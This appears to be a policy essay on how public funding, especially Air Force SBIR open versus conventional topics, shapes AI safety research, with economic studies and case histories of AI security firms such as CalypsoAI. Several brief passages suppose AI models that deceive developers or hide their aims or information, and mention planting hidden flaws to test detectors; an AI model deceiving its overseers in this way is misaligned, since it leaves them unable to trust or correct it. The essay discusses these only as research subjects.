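*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of SBIR, compares two ways of asking for proposals. It uses records from the Air Force, which has run both kinds of competition side by side since 2018. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. This gave them access to scores and the names of losing firms, which the Air Force never publishes.

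Each SBIR competition is for a "topic". In a Conventional topic, the Air Force describes the technology it wants, often in great detail. One topic was for a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft, and another was for a "Cyber Attack model using game theory". In an Open topic, a firm may propose any technology it thinks the Air Force could use. The Air Force began running Open topics in May 2018, partly because SBIR mills kept winning and few of their projects led to anything useful. In 2019, about a quarter of the Defense Department's SBIR winners had not won an award in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy.

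A Conventional Phase I award pays about $150,000 for nine months of work. An Open award pays about $50,000 for three months, during which the firm is supposed to find a partner inside the Air Force that might buy the product. The firm also delivers a report on whether its technology could work for the Air Force. The competitions are otherwise alike. Three evaluators independently score each proposal on technology, team and commercialization, and the top scorers win, as many as the budget allows.

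Howell and her coauthors had 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms, dating from 2003 to 2019. The data has gaps because the Air Force accidentally destroyed several years of records. For their main analysis, they used 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 applied to Open topics and 1,227 to Conventional ones.

Within each topic they gave the lowest-scoring winner a rank of 1 and the highest-scoring loser a rank of −1. Leaving out the controls for rank, score and topic, their model is

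outcome = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open

Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 for Open topics and 0 for Conventional ones. The effect of a Conventional award is β₁, and the effect of an Open award is β₁ + β₂. For later defense contracts, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points and β₂ was 20.0, so an Open award raised the chance of a contract by 11.4 points. The table gives the main results, in percentage points, from the accepted manuscript of Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024).

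| Outcome by January 2023 | Average for the sample | Effect of a Conventional award | Effect of an Open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR, over $50,000 | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of high originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one later SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

A patent's originality score measures how widely its citations to earlier patents are spread across technical classes. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of citations in each class. A patent that cites only one class scores 0, and one that divides its citations evenly among four classes scores 0.75. High originality means a score above the median.

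Open awards led to more contracts, investment and patents, while Conventional awards led mainly to more SBIR awards. The published article's abstract reports the same pattern. The result on repeat awards is the weakest in the table, significant only at the 10% level, but it also appears in a much larger set of Conventional proposals from before 2017. Among these, winning raised the chance of further awards by 5.7 percentage points and again had no positive effect on contracts, venture capital or patents. The Conventional results are therefore unlikely to be explained simply by Open topics drawing away the good projects.

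The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The confidence interval for defense contracts is wide, with the reported p-value implying a range of roughly 2 to 21 points, and there were only six Open competitions. A working paper, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021), revised in 2023, used a different sample of about 3,200 firms and put the effects of an Open award at 9.8 points for defense contracts and 6 for venture capital. The venture capital figure doubled between versions.

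### Better competitions or different firms?

Among first-time applicants, 9.7% of those applying to Open topics had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% of those applying to Conventional topics. More of the Open applicants were also in San Francisco, Boston or New York. If Open awards worked only because these firms were better placed to use them, an agency that opened up its topics without attracting such firms would gain little.

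Howell and colleagues tested this with 507 firms that had applied to Conventional topics before they applied to an Open one. Winning the Open award raised these firms' chance of getting a defense contract by 16.4 percentage points and a patent by 11.2. It raised their chance of getting venture capital by 6.2 points, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for age, size and technology.

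They also looked for differences among the Conventional topics. They used text-comparison software to measure how varied the ideas in each topic's proposals were, and treated wide variety as a sign of a loosely worded request. Winning lowered the chance of a patent by 3.4 percentage points in the more tightly worded two-thirds of topics and raised it by about 4 points in the loosest third. The effect on venture capital again did not clearly differ between the two groups.

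Openness therefore seems to help with patents, and probably with contracts, even among similar firms. For venture capital, the type of firm matters more than openness. Among firms with about five employees or fewer, which include many new safety companies, Open awards were not measurably more likely than Conventional ones to lead to defense contracts.

At about the same time, the Air Force also began offering to match money that Open winners raised from investors or other government offices before Phase II. The authors conclude that openness attracted investors even without this offer, and when they excluded matched investments, the effect on venture capital was still 9.3 points. But the two rounds without a match had only 235 first-time applicants, and the estimate for those firms was 2.4 points with a margin of error of about 19 points, which is too imprecise to settle the question.

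### What this means for safety research

The Air Force results show what happens when firms, rather than the agency, choose the problem. They aren't evidence for or against commercial tests, because evaluators gave every proposal a commercialization score in both kinds of competition. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a funder stopped asking about the market. Who chooses the problem and whether to apply a commercial test are separate decisions. NSF, for example, made all its SBIR awards through open topics between 2019 and 2021, and it also has an explicit commercial criterion.

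The outcomes the study measures are commercial too. A firm might spend its $50,000 finding out why drone vision systems fail in a certain kind of glare, then publish the answer, and every drone maker might fix the fault. The study would record no benefit unless the firm also got a contract, an investor or a patent. Another firm might win an award for a tool that checks how a drone identifies targets, then abandon it and sell the Air Force scheduling software. The study would count that as a success because it links later contracts to firms, not to particular technologies.

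The paper justifies using contracts by arguing that the military can't use the results of an SBIR project unless it signs a further contract outside the programme. That is sensible for a battery or a sensor, which somebody has to manufacture, but less convincing for knowledge. An officer who reads a report on how a type of model fails can change a test procedure without buying anything.

Venture capital is an even stranger measure of success for this kind of work. *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025) covers 10,603 small firms that had received SBIR awards or early venture investment. About a fifth had only the investment, and nearly all the rest had only an SBIR award. So most SBIR firms are not the sort that venture capitalists back, and a firm doing useful safety research for a government office might never seek venture capital.

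Still, there is a good case that Open topics help firms with safety tools to sell. An Air Force laboratory can't write a topic about a failure it has never heard of. With an Open topic, a small company that can detect when a language model is hiding information from its user can explain why the Air Force should care. Howell and colleagues think the programme works largely because firms bring in technologies that Defense didn't know about or didn't know how to use, then show investors that a very large customer is interested. About half of the winners' later defense contracts came from outside the Air Force, so if one service overlooks a tool, another might buy it. Open topics also had a larger advantage among firms outside the aerospace and defense industry, as most AI safety companies would be.

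Open topics are aimed at firms that already have a commercial technology under development, even at an early stage. The award's three months and $50,000 are enough to adapt a product and look for a customer, but not to answer a hard research question. One of the paper's success stories is Aevum, which designs rockets for launch from drones. It won an Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. The award can hardly have produced a new rocket in two months, though it may have helped Aevum find its customer. A safety company with a working monitoring product could benefit in the same way, but a group still trying to work out whether such monitoring is possible would have little to show a partner after three months.

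Both readings are probably right, but about different research. Open topics seem to be a good way to find safety tools that are nearly ready and that the military hasn't thought to request. Specified topics may work better for non-commercial safety research, because an agency can ask for work that no firm would propose as a product. The request for a game-theory model of cyber attacks is an example, and an agency could also ask for a study of how rival military AI systems might provoke each other. Myers and colleagues defend SBIR on similar grounds, arguing that the government sometimes knows about a need with great social value and little private return, and that a small firm can meet it if somebody specifies the task.

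The poor record of Conventional awards is only partial evidence against this idea. Many were probably a waste of money if their main product was another SBIR award. But the data would not show whether some produced a model or a test method that Air Force staff used directly. Myers and colleagues want future evaluations to examine what firms invent because of SBIR, as well as which firms do the inventing. Researchers could do this for safety research by using the Air Force's ranked lists to compare what firms above and below the award cutoff published or released for free, then checking who used it.

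## How the source of money changes what is studied

The SBIR studies measure how much innovation follows an award. Four other studies examine which problems researchers work on, and what they do with the results, when their funding comes from a different source. None of the four covers AI or a commercial test in a public programme, but they are relevant because such a test makes a public funder choose projects much as a private investor would, as Wallsten complained about SBIR.

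### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

By 2015 American regulators had approved only six drugs to prevent any type of cancer, and none to prevent lung cancer. In the previous five years they had approved eight drugs to treat lung cancer, all for patients with the most advanced form. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked whether the time needed for testing explains part of this pattern. A company must usually show that its cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes many years if they would have lived a long time anyway. They compared a prostate cancer trial in patients whose cancer had spread, which took 3 years and had a private sponsor, with one in patients with early cancer, which took 18 years and was funded by the National Cancer Institute, a government agency.

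In their model, a company develops a drug if the profit it expects is greater than the cost, c. In the simplest case, where rivals copy the drug as soon as its patent ends, the condition is

p × π × [(ηδ)^a + (ηδ)^(a+1) + … + (ηδ)^(b−1)] > c

The chance that the drug works is p, and π is the yearly profit. The drug reaches the market in year a and the patent expires in year b, both counted from the invention. Society values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now. The term η, which is at most 1, allows for companies being more impatient than society. A longer wait to reach the market raises a and leaves fewer years of patent-protected sales.

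Suppose a drug is certain to work, its patent lasts 20 years, the company discounts each year of waiting by 10%, and society discounts it by 5%. If testing takes 18 years instead of 3, the drug loses about 95% of its value to the company, but only a little over half of its value to society if patients keep using it indefinitely. Private companies will therefore never develop some drugs that are well worth having.

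To look for these missing drugs, Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. They sorted patients into 201 groups, most of them covering one type of cancer at one stage. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which had a rate of about 70%. About 500 trials were for prevention. Across the 201 groups, those with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average.

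This could mean that early cancers are harder to treat, or that patients with late cancers want drugs more. Blood cancers help test these explanations because regulators often approve drugs for them using a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Doctors can count blood cells within months instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. At a given survival rate, blood cancers also had about 112% more trials than other cancers. But where patients die quickly, so that a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This suggests that the wait itself discourages companies from running trials.

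Society also prefers quick results, so a preference for short trials isn't necessarily a mistake. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials. Where survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. Each of the six prevention drugs was approved either through publicly funded trials or with the help of a surrogate endpoint.

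The sponsor is unknown for about half of the trials, and Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* argues that the registry Budish and colleagues used contains a non-random subset of all cancer trials. These problems make the totals doubtful, but they would undermine the comparison between early and late cancers only if the registry was more likely to miss private trials of early cancers than of late ones.

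Budish and colleagues also estimated that if progress against other cancers had matched progress against blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. They call the estimate rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate also doesn't measure how much private companies distort research, because quicker trials would have helped patients even if companies were as willing to wait as society is.

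### Does AI safety have the same delay?

Some AI safety research also takes a long time to produce results, such as work on a theory of how a more advanced model might come to deceive its developers. A start-up that needs revenue within two years can't wait for it, and neither can a programme that asks for a product plan at the feasibility stage, so the impatience in the cancer model applies here too.

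The role of patents probably carries over less well to AI, because many safety results are methods or explanations that a company could not easily patent or would rather keep secret. But AI products have short lives even without patents. Developers replace their models within months, so a three-year study of one model may describe a system that nobody uses any more. If the results apply only to that model, they lose their value to society as well as to the company, and dropping the study is not a distortion. Commercial pressure does the most harm to slow research whose results would still apply to later models.

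AI researchers use test scores much like surrogate endpoints, as stand-ins for how safely a system will behave over years of use. A good test could make long-term safety research more commercial, because a company could show a buyer an improvement now. But someone has to find out whether the test predicts long-term behavior. Budish and colleagues describe how the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as risk factors for heart disease. Companies then used these measurements to win approval for heart drugs. No single company had much reason to pay for the study, because the benefits would have gone largely to its rivals. Research that validates safety tests has the same problem, so it is a good candidate for public funding that doesn't require commercial viability.

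A bad surrogate endpoint can draw money toward treatments that don't work. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates in American cancer approvals since 1992. About a third were the first use of that surrogate in a particular type of cancer, and in those cases its link to survival was often weak or absent. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* adds that validating a surrogate takes many trials, which uses up some of the time the surrogate was meant to save. Quick measurements haven't moved most research to early disease. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, only a third of the trials used survival as their main endpoint, yet two thirds concerned palliative treatment.

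AI safety tests are even harder to validate than surrogate endpoints in cancer research, which can eventually be compared with deaths. There is no long record of AI catastrophes against which to check a test for catastrophic behaviour. A company could sell steadily improving scores for years before anyone learned that they did little to predict such behaviour.

### When universities lose federal money

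In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, cut its spending on university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason officials gave was that companies were paying for more university research. Officials could now give the same reason for cutting AI safety funding, since AI companies pay for some of that research. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, examined what happens to research when private money replaces federal money.

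Babina and colleagues used grant records from 22 American universities for 2001 to 2017, which list every employee on each grant, and linked them to patents, biomedical publications and tax records. They found 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They compared the roughly 1,300 people in the data who had relied on one of these programmes for most of their funding with about 16,700 people who relied on programmes that never had such a cut.

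The agencies usually made these cuts because they had decided to spend more on another programme that year, which makes it less likely that the fields had simply run out of good ideas. Patenting and the founding of high-tech companies in the wider economy also didn't change in those fields, and they probably would have if the science had stalled.

After a cut, a researcher's federal funding fell by about 28%, but total funding fell by only 14%. The private share of funding rose by 3 percentage points, from an average of 13%. In fields that already had private funders, private money rose by 29%, though this estimate is only borderline significant. The table shows how the research changed, with averages per person per year.

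| Outcome | Average | Change after the cut | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working at a brand-new high-tech company | 0.23% | −0.18 points | about −80% |
| Having a patent | 0.23% | +0.26 points | roughly doubled |
| Biomedical publications | 0.302 | −0.047 | −15% |
| Basic publications | 0.085 | −0.022 | −26% |
| Applied publications | 0.165 | −0.005 | −3%, not significant |
| Publications that patents later cite | 0.043 | +0.012 | +29% |

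The drop in total publications is no longer statistically significant when Babina and colleagues allow for similarities among researchers in the same department or field. The drops in basic publications and in publications that are highly cited or in leading journals remain significant.

Less money could explain why researchers published less, but not why they patented more. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is who owns the results. Federal grants typically leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, while corporate research contracts give the sponsor broad rights. The extra patents were mostly narrow and little cited, and more of them belonged to companies. Over 40% of company-owned patents belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

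These results fit the prediction that researchers who move from open grants to commercial funding will publish less, but they don't isolate the effect of the funding source, because the researchers also had less money overall. The results also raise a problem for supporters of commercial viability requirements, who want public research to lead to new companies, because open federal money did this better than the mix of funding that replaced it. However, an SBIR award differs from a corporate contract because the firm that receives it normally keeps the rights to what it invents.

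If a company sponsors a university AI safety project on how models hide information, its contract may let it delay the paper or keep any detection tool the project produces. A university group that wants to study a company's most advanced model may need the company's permission, even if the government pays the group's salaries.

But the loss of open research may be smaller in AI than in biomedicine. An AI researcher can post a paper and its code online almost for free. AI companies also have reasons to publish safety work, such as attracting staff, reassuring regulators and getting outsiders to find mistakes. Babina and colleagues could count only biomedical publications, so their data provide almost no evidence about how much computer scientists publish after a funding cut.

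The cuts were also narrow and brief. When one programme shrinks, a few hundred researchers can look for private sponsors, but if many programmes shrink at once, researchers from all of them will approach the same companies. The American cuts of 2025 could provide evidence about this. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported an estimate by economists at American University that even a quarter of the threatened cuts would shrink the economy by 3.8%, but the estimate doesn't cover which subjects researchers would abandon.

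### The price of a new subject

Funders can draw researchers to a neglected problem by offering money for work on it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get researchers to change subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues calls for applications with money set aside for particular topics, such as brain tumors in children. Myers studied 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009, along with applicants' earlier and later publications. A typical call offered $2 million to $3 million in total.

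In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) compared NIH applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. This comparison made it possible to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the scientist. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years.

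Myers then measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each call, and looked at who applied. If scientists ignore a generous call slightly outside their field, it must take a lot of money to make them change subject. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change subject by 30%, a common amount of change in the data. That is far more than NIH pays under any of its usual grants. An abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), describes the cost differently: a qualitatively small change of direction takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

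If AI safety researchers are like these scientists, small commercial awards won't change what most of them study. NSF's largest Phase I award is $305,000, less than a twelfth of $4 million. Researchers whose work already has a market would apply, and most others would stay away or describe the same work in commercial terms. The commercial test would then mainly determine who gets the money. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would affect their research. Their answers similarly suggest that a grant's design matters more for who applies than for what the winners do. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among researchers with permanent jobs, which few start-up founders have.

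Changing subject may be easier in AI, though. A cancer laboratory has specialized equipment and staff who trained for years on one disease. Someone who trains language models to write code can use many of the same skills to study why models deceive people. If switching is easier, modest public programmes could draw many people into safety research, but a commercial viability requirement could just as easily draw them out of work that has no buyer. Moving from language models to mathematical proofs of safety would probably still be difficult.

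Naming the topic may still be worthwhile, because NIH's calls attracted more productive scientists, and Myers concluded that this may have more than made up for the extra cost. But a government that named a neglected safety problem would have to keep funding work on it, because a single round of grants might move researchers to it for only a few years.

### Working for a government customer

A mission test can also pull researchers away from work that other academics value. Brent Goldfarb studied academics funded by a programme at NASA, the US space agency, which needed research for its own purposes. An early version of the study, Goldfarb (2001), found that staying with the programme hurt a researcher's academic reputation, which gave researchers a reason to look for funding with fewer restrictions. NASA also had difficulty identifying researchers who would produce knowledge it could use.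 The study later appeared in a journal as *The effect of government contracting on academic research* (2008).

This resembles the multitask problem, because a report that answers NASA's question may not produce a paper that other scientists want to read. Similarly, an AI researcher could spend a year testing one military system and be unable to publish the details. The researchers with the best alternatives would be the most likely to leave, which could weaken even a well-funded government programme.

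A researcher's reputation may suffer less in AI safety, where a well-designed test can bring its author both a government contract and many citations. That depends on whether the agency lets the researcher release the test. An agency that wants good academics to stay could promise them the right to publish everything except the details that would help an attacker.

Companies may respond to a government customer differently than academics do. Belenzon and Cioaca (2022), in *Buyers of First Resort*, studied $5.9 trillion in US government contracts with 4,520 publicly traded companies between 1980 and 2015, using publications to measure the companies' scientific research. They argue that companies invest in research to improve their chances of winning guaranteed government sales. If an agency that plans to buy large numbers of AI systems made clear that it would choose suppliers partly on how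 well they understood their systems' failures, companies might pay for research that no private customer had asked for. They would have much less reason to study failures outside the contract, such as those that occur when their systems encounter a rival country's.

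## Which AI safety products small firms have sold

A firm succeeds by the standards of the small business programmes when someone pays for its technology with money from outside the programmes' budgets. A few firms have done this with tools that test, guard or monitor AI systems. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the government keeps poor records of what happens after an award.

### What counts as a success

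Any outside-funded work that "derives from, extends, or completes" an earlier SBIR or STTR project can count as Phase III, which the programs call commercialization. According to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), any federal agency can make a Phase III award, of any size and at any time, and a subcontract from a large defense company can also count. The money can pay for further research, so a firm can reach Phase III without having a product to sell.

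In May 2025 GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts, rejected a complaint about an Air Force plan to buy from one company without competition. Covington's *Digital Force Technologies, Inc* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the ruling, explains that an agency may treat a purchase as Phase III even if only one part of the system came from SBIR work. For example, if the Air Force bought a $20 million control system for drones that included a small monitoring tool from an SBIR project, the whole $20 million could count as Phase III.

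Missing records are probably a bigger problem than inflated ones. SBA tracks Phases I and II, but agencies pay for Phase III from their general budgets. The main federal contract database has a field for marking Phase III contracts, but GAO reported in September 2025 that the field was optional. The database also omits Phase I and II awards made as grants. Firms have few obligations to report sales after an award ends, and SBA officials told GAO that federal contracts are only a small part of all Phase III awards. GAO concluded that the data weren't reliable enough to show whether open or conventional topics lead to more sales.

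The Defense Department has "no systematic way of tracking Phase III funding", according to the National Academies. Some offices identify Phase III contracts only in the contract description or an internal note, so a count of official labels misses many of them. *America's Seed Fund* (Cohen, 2026) also lists Phase III documentation among the department's problems. Contracting officers must now cite the earlier SBIR or STTR contract when they record a new Phase II or Phase III contract, according to the Navy SBIR/STTR Program's *Transitions Newsletter* (2026). This will help auditors trace new government purchases, but not sales to private customers such as banks.

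An agency could instead measure how far a technology has matured. Engineers in aerospace and defense use a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for an idea to 9 for successful use. The Department of Defense doesn't record these levels consistently for its SBIR projects. The National Academies want the department to require them in every application, which would give firms credit for progress that hasn't yet led to a sale. But the scale describes technology that someone will eventually put into service, so an explanation of why a class of models deceives its users has no obvious place on it.

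### Counting the money that follows

Because the labels were so unreliable, the National Academies' committee counted the other federal money that firms with SBIR or STTR awards received. Of 5,919 firms that won Defense awards between 2012 and 2020, 63% also received at least $1.5 million in federal funding from outside the programmes. Defense spent $13.5 billion on the awards and more than four times as much, $59.2 billion, on other contracts with the same firms.

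The committee warned against reading this ratio as a return on investment, since the $59.2 billion is government spending. The ratio also covers all of a firm's Defense contracts, including any unrelated to its SBIR project. The committee found that award winners were about 20 percentage points more likely to get Defense contracts than other small firms doing federal research, but it presented this as a correlation. Firms that apply to Defense for a small award have already shown that they want Defense as a customer.

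For safety research, the type of contract matters more than the total. Of the firms that won other Defense money, 85% got it for research. The committee reported that only 15% had procurement contracts, under which the department buys goods or services for use. It suggested that military technology takes a long time to reach procurement. Whatever the reason, a safety company with an interested military office could keep winning research contracts for years without selling a finished product, so in this respect the mission test is easier to pass than a market test would be.

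### Firms that live on repeated awards

In March 2024, GAO examined the companies that critics call SBIR mills. It found 22 firms that had each won at least 50 Phase II awards between fiscal years 2011 and 2020. They made up less than 1% of Phase II winners but received 11% of the awards. The table compares the sales and investment these firms reported per dollar of Phase II money with those reported by firms that had won 16 to 49 awards.

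| Source of sales and investment | Firms with 16–49 awards | Firms with 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| Private buyers and investors | $0.32 | $0.19 |
| Federal Phase III awards | $0.26 | $0.17 |
| Other federal sources | $0.17 | $0.08 |
| Total | $1.15 | $0.89 |

Sales figures can overstate a firm's commercial success because most of this money came from the government. Private sources supplied 28% of the total for the firms with fewer awards and only 21% for the 22 frequent winners. A firm could look commercially successful even if one government department funded its research and bought its products.

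The National Academies view frequent winners more favorably. They found that firms with more than 50 Phase I awards were more likely than other small firms to obtain patents, private investment and Defense procurement contracts. Cohen similarly sees a defense firm's repeated awards as a sign of accumulated skill rather than abuse.

Much of this disagreement could come from whether each side counts firms or awards. GAO linked 3.4% of the frequent winners' Phase II awards to a patent, compared with 4.2% for firms with 15 awards or fewer. If each award has an independent chance of producing a patent, a firm with 50 awards at the lower rate has an 82% chance of at least one patent, while a firm with two awards at the higher rate has a chance of about 8%. The frequent winner is therefore far more likely to have a patent, even though each of its awards is slightly less likely to produce one. The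 rate per award is more useful to an agency deciding who should get its next award.

Firms that win awards often may still be a good place for safety research that only a government wants. On average, each employs 44 lead researchers who have run Defense-funded projects, and these firms handle the paperwork that keeps some scientists from applying. But the stricter sales benchmarks that Congress set for them in 2022 count only private sales and investment. The National Academies criticize this as unfair to companies whose main customer is the government, and their committee wants Congress to count federal funding as well.

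Benchmarks can also make research more cautious. The 2022 law requires firms with more than 50 Phase I awards in five years to win at least one Phase II award for every two Phase I awards. Representatives of five of the ten firms GAO interviewed said their firms could respond by focusing on lower-risk ideas. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this response, since the benchmark rewards a firm for advancing to the next phase but not for finding out that an ambitious idea doesn't work.

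Sales figures can also understate what an award achieved. The military may abandon a line of research because a project failed, which saves money but produces no contract. A larger company may buy the firm or license its patent, and the technology then reaches the military under another name. For these reasons, the National Academies expect their own figures to be too low.

### CalypsoAI moves from military tests to chatbots

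CalypsoAI, a company that tests and protects AI systems, is the best-documented case of a safety firm that won SBIR awards and later found private buyers. From November 2019 to April 2020, the Navy paid it $149,855 to study how to test and certify machine learning models before deployment, according to Inknowvation's *(9) Trusted (Certified) AI*, a copy of the public award record. The Air Force gave it $49,983 for a second feasibility study and then $3.25 million for development work that ran until January 2022. CalypsoAI planned to use this money to adapt its main product, Vespr, for the Air Force, according to Inknowvation's *Secure AI*. Vespr helped developers check a model's performance, explain its output and look for security weaknesses.

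A third project brought CalypsoAI another $784,842 between 2021 and 2023. Its purpose was to test models that interpret radar images, in cooperation with the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, according to Inknowvation's *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions*. CalypsoAI said in its proposal that government users buy models from outside vendors with little insight into them. An independent test can provide that insight. The three projects brought in about $4.2 million in total.

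Mitchell Sipus, who led the third project, named the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force and the Coast Guard as users of the company's tests. In GovCon Wire's *CalypsoAI's Mitchell Sipus*, Sipus said that an agency could upload an algorithm and test data and get back a report on the algorithm's performance, and described the tests as "rooted in current research efforts at top universities". The company did valuable work in making that research reliable and easy for agencies to use, but it depended on other people having done the research first.

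By 2025 CalypsoAI was selling to private companies that use chatbots and other generative AI. In its sale announcement, the company said these customers wanted tests that put AI systems under pressure, guardrails that adapt as models change, and records they could audit. F5, a large maker of software that secures and speeds up business applications, bought CalypsoAI that September for $180 million. According to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025), this was more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised. F5 then introduced F5 AI Guardrails, which Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI* describes as security for running AI models and agents.

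SBIR supporters could fairly call this sale a success, but it is hard to tell how much the SBIR work added to the price. The Air Force paid for tests of military models, while F5 wanted to protect its customers' chatbots and agents. Some of the methods and staff experience probably carried over, but the company had also raised private money and already had a product when it won its largest award.

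SBIR records could also miss a later military purchase. Phase III awards have no company size limit, so even F5, with $780 million in revenue in a single quarter, might be able to receive one as CalypsoAI's successor. But if the Air Force bought F5's guardrails through an ordinary software contract and nobody noted the connection, the purchase wouldn't count as a result of SBIR.

### Other tools for the Air Force and Army

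HiddenLayer, a Texas company that sells security for AI models, won a $1.25 million Air Force award in October 2023, which it said it would use to apply its existing security platform to Air Force problems (HiddenLayer, 2023). Six months later it won $1.8 million through STTR for software that detects and responds to attacks on AI systems (HiddenLayer, 2024). The University at Buffalo is its research partner, so this award for a commercial product also supports academics.

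Arize AI, a California company, won about $1.2 million from the Air Force for a 12-month project. The company is adapting its engineering tools for NIPRGPT, a chatbot on the military's unclassified network, according to its *Arize's AI and agent engineering tools will be adapted*. The Army gave Striveworks a Phase II award for a service that compares AI models and looks for hidden weaknesses. The Army was already using Striveworks' wider software platform in a programme to modernize its command systems, according to Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II*.

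All three companies already had something to sell. HiddenLayer's first award and the Arize award were Direct-to-Phase II awards, which let a firm skip the feasibility stage if it has already done equivalent work with other money. This is the additionality paradox again, since the firms best placed to win had already shown that they could pay for early research without SBIR. The awards may still have led to useful work, because adapting a tool to a closed military network costs money, and a firm with plenty of private customers might not have done it otherwise.

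Two smaller projects began at an earlier stage of product development. ObjectSecurity, a San Diego company that has supplied defense agencies for over 20 years, won a Phase I award to make the output of large language models easier to explain and moderate. Of the six firms, it came closest to interpretability research. It planned to analyse the components of a model and promised to present the results so that people without technical training could understand them, which a university group might not have done. ObjectSecurity now also offers its AI assurance tools to private industry.

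ResilienX won a Phase I award from the Air Force on 30 June 2026, less than three months after Congress revived the SBIR programme. It is developing a way to monitor the AI models that drones rely on, according to OrangeSlices AI's *ResilienX Wins AFWERX SBIR Phase I for Explainable AI Model-Health Monitoring*. A model that worked in the laboratory can behave differently when weather, sensors or missions change. The award is evidence that the Air Force will fund this kind of monitoring, but it is too recent to show whether anyone will buy it.

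### What the customers wanted

Each of these projects addressed a problem the customer already had. An intelligence centre needed to know whether it could rely on a radar model, and the Air Force was responsible for a chatbot. The customer could also check the result. For example, a buyer can measure how often a radar model mistakes one vehicle for another, then see whether the testing tool predicted those errors.

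A tool for detecting whether a future model will hide its aims is harder to sell. No procurement officer is responsible for that model yet, and if the tool finds nothing, the buyer can't tell whether the model is honest or the tool doesn't work. A firm could partly solve this by planting hidden flaws in models and showing that its tool finds them. Customers could test this, but it wouldn't prove that the tool works on flaws that arise by accident.

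Commercial customers also tend to buy safety products so they can use more AI. CalypsoAI's profile on Inknowvation describes the firm as "accelerating the adoption of Artificial Intelligence" by securing models and reporting on them. This can be good for safety, because developers will run a test they need before release. But it gives a company less reason to study problems that no product can yet fix, since the honest advice to customers would be to delay using AI.

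These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because companies announce awards and acquisitions, but few announce that the Air Force lost interest or that a prototype never worked. They also don't test the prediction that award records contain few studies of how AI systems fail when they interact, because a search for safety products will mostly find products whether or not such studies are common. To test it, a researcher would have to classify a large random sample of awards.

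### What stays private

Some safety firms depend on private financing instead. Goodfire works on interpretability and Gray Swan tests the security of AI systems, and both publish some of their research. Publishing can attract customers, who may prefer to hire the people who invented a method they have read about. But customers have good reason to keep secret any weaknesses that testing finds in their own systems.

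Public money doesn't guarantee more openness. According to GAO, SBIR and STTR give firms exclusive rights for 20 years to the data and software they produce, and the government can't release them for commercial use without written permission. Some firms avoid patents because a patent would reveal the idea. A company that used an SBIR award to learn how to certify AI models could therefore keep the method to itself for two decades. It could also publish the method immediately, but the programme doesn't reward publication.

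### Rules that create customers

Regulation can create demand for safety products where the market doesn't. CalypsoAI's software included features to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act and its data protection law, according to SecurityBrief US. A company subject to these laws needs evidence that its AI system complies, and it may pay a specialist for that evidence. The threat of fines can also give a company a financial reason to avoid harming people who aren't its customers.

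In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so some customers who would buy safety products to comply have less reason to buy now. A company that buys a test only to satisfy a regulator will probably choose the cheapest one the regulator accepts, so whether the rule makes AI safer depends on how well the regulator can tell good tests from bad ones.

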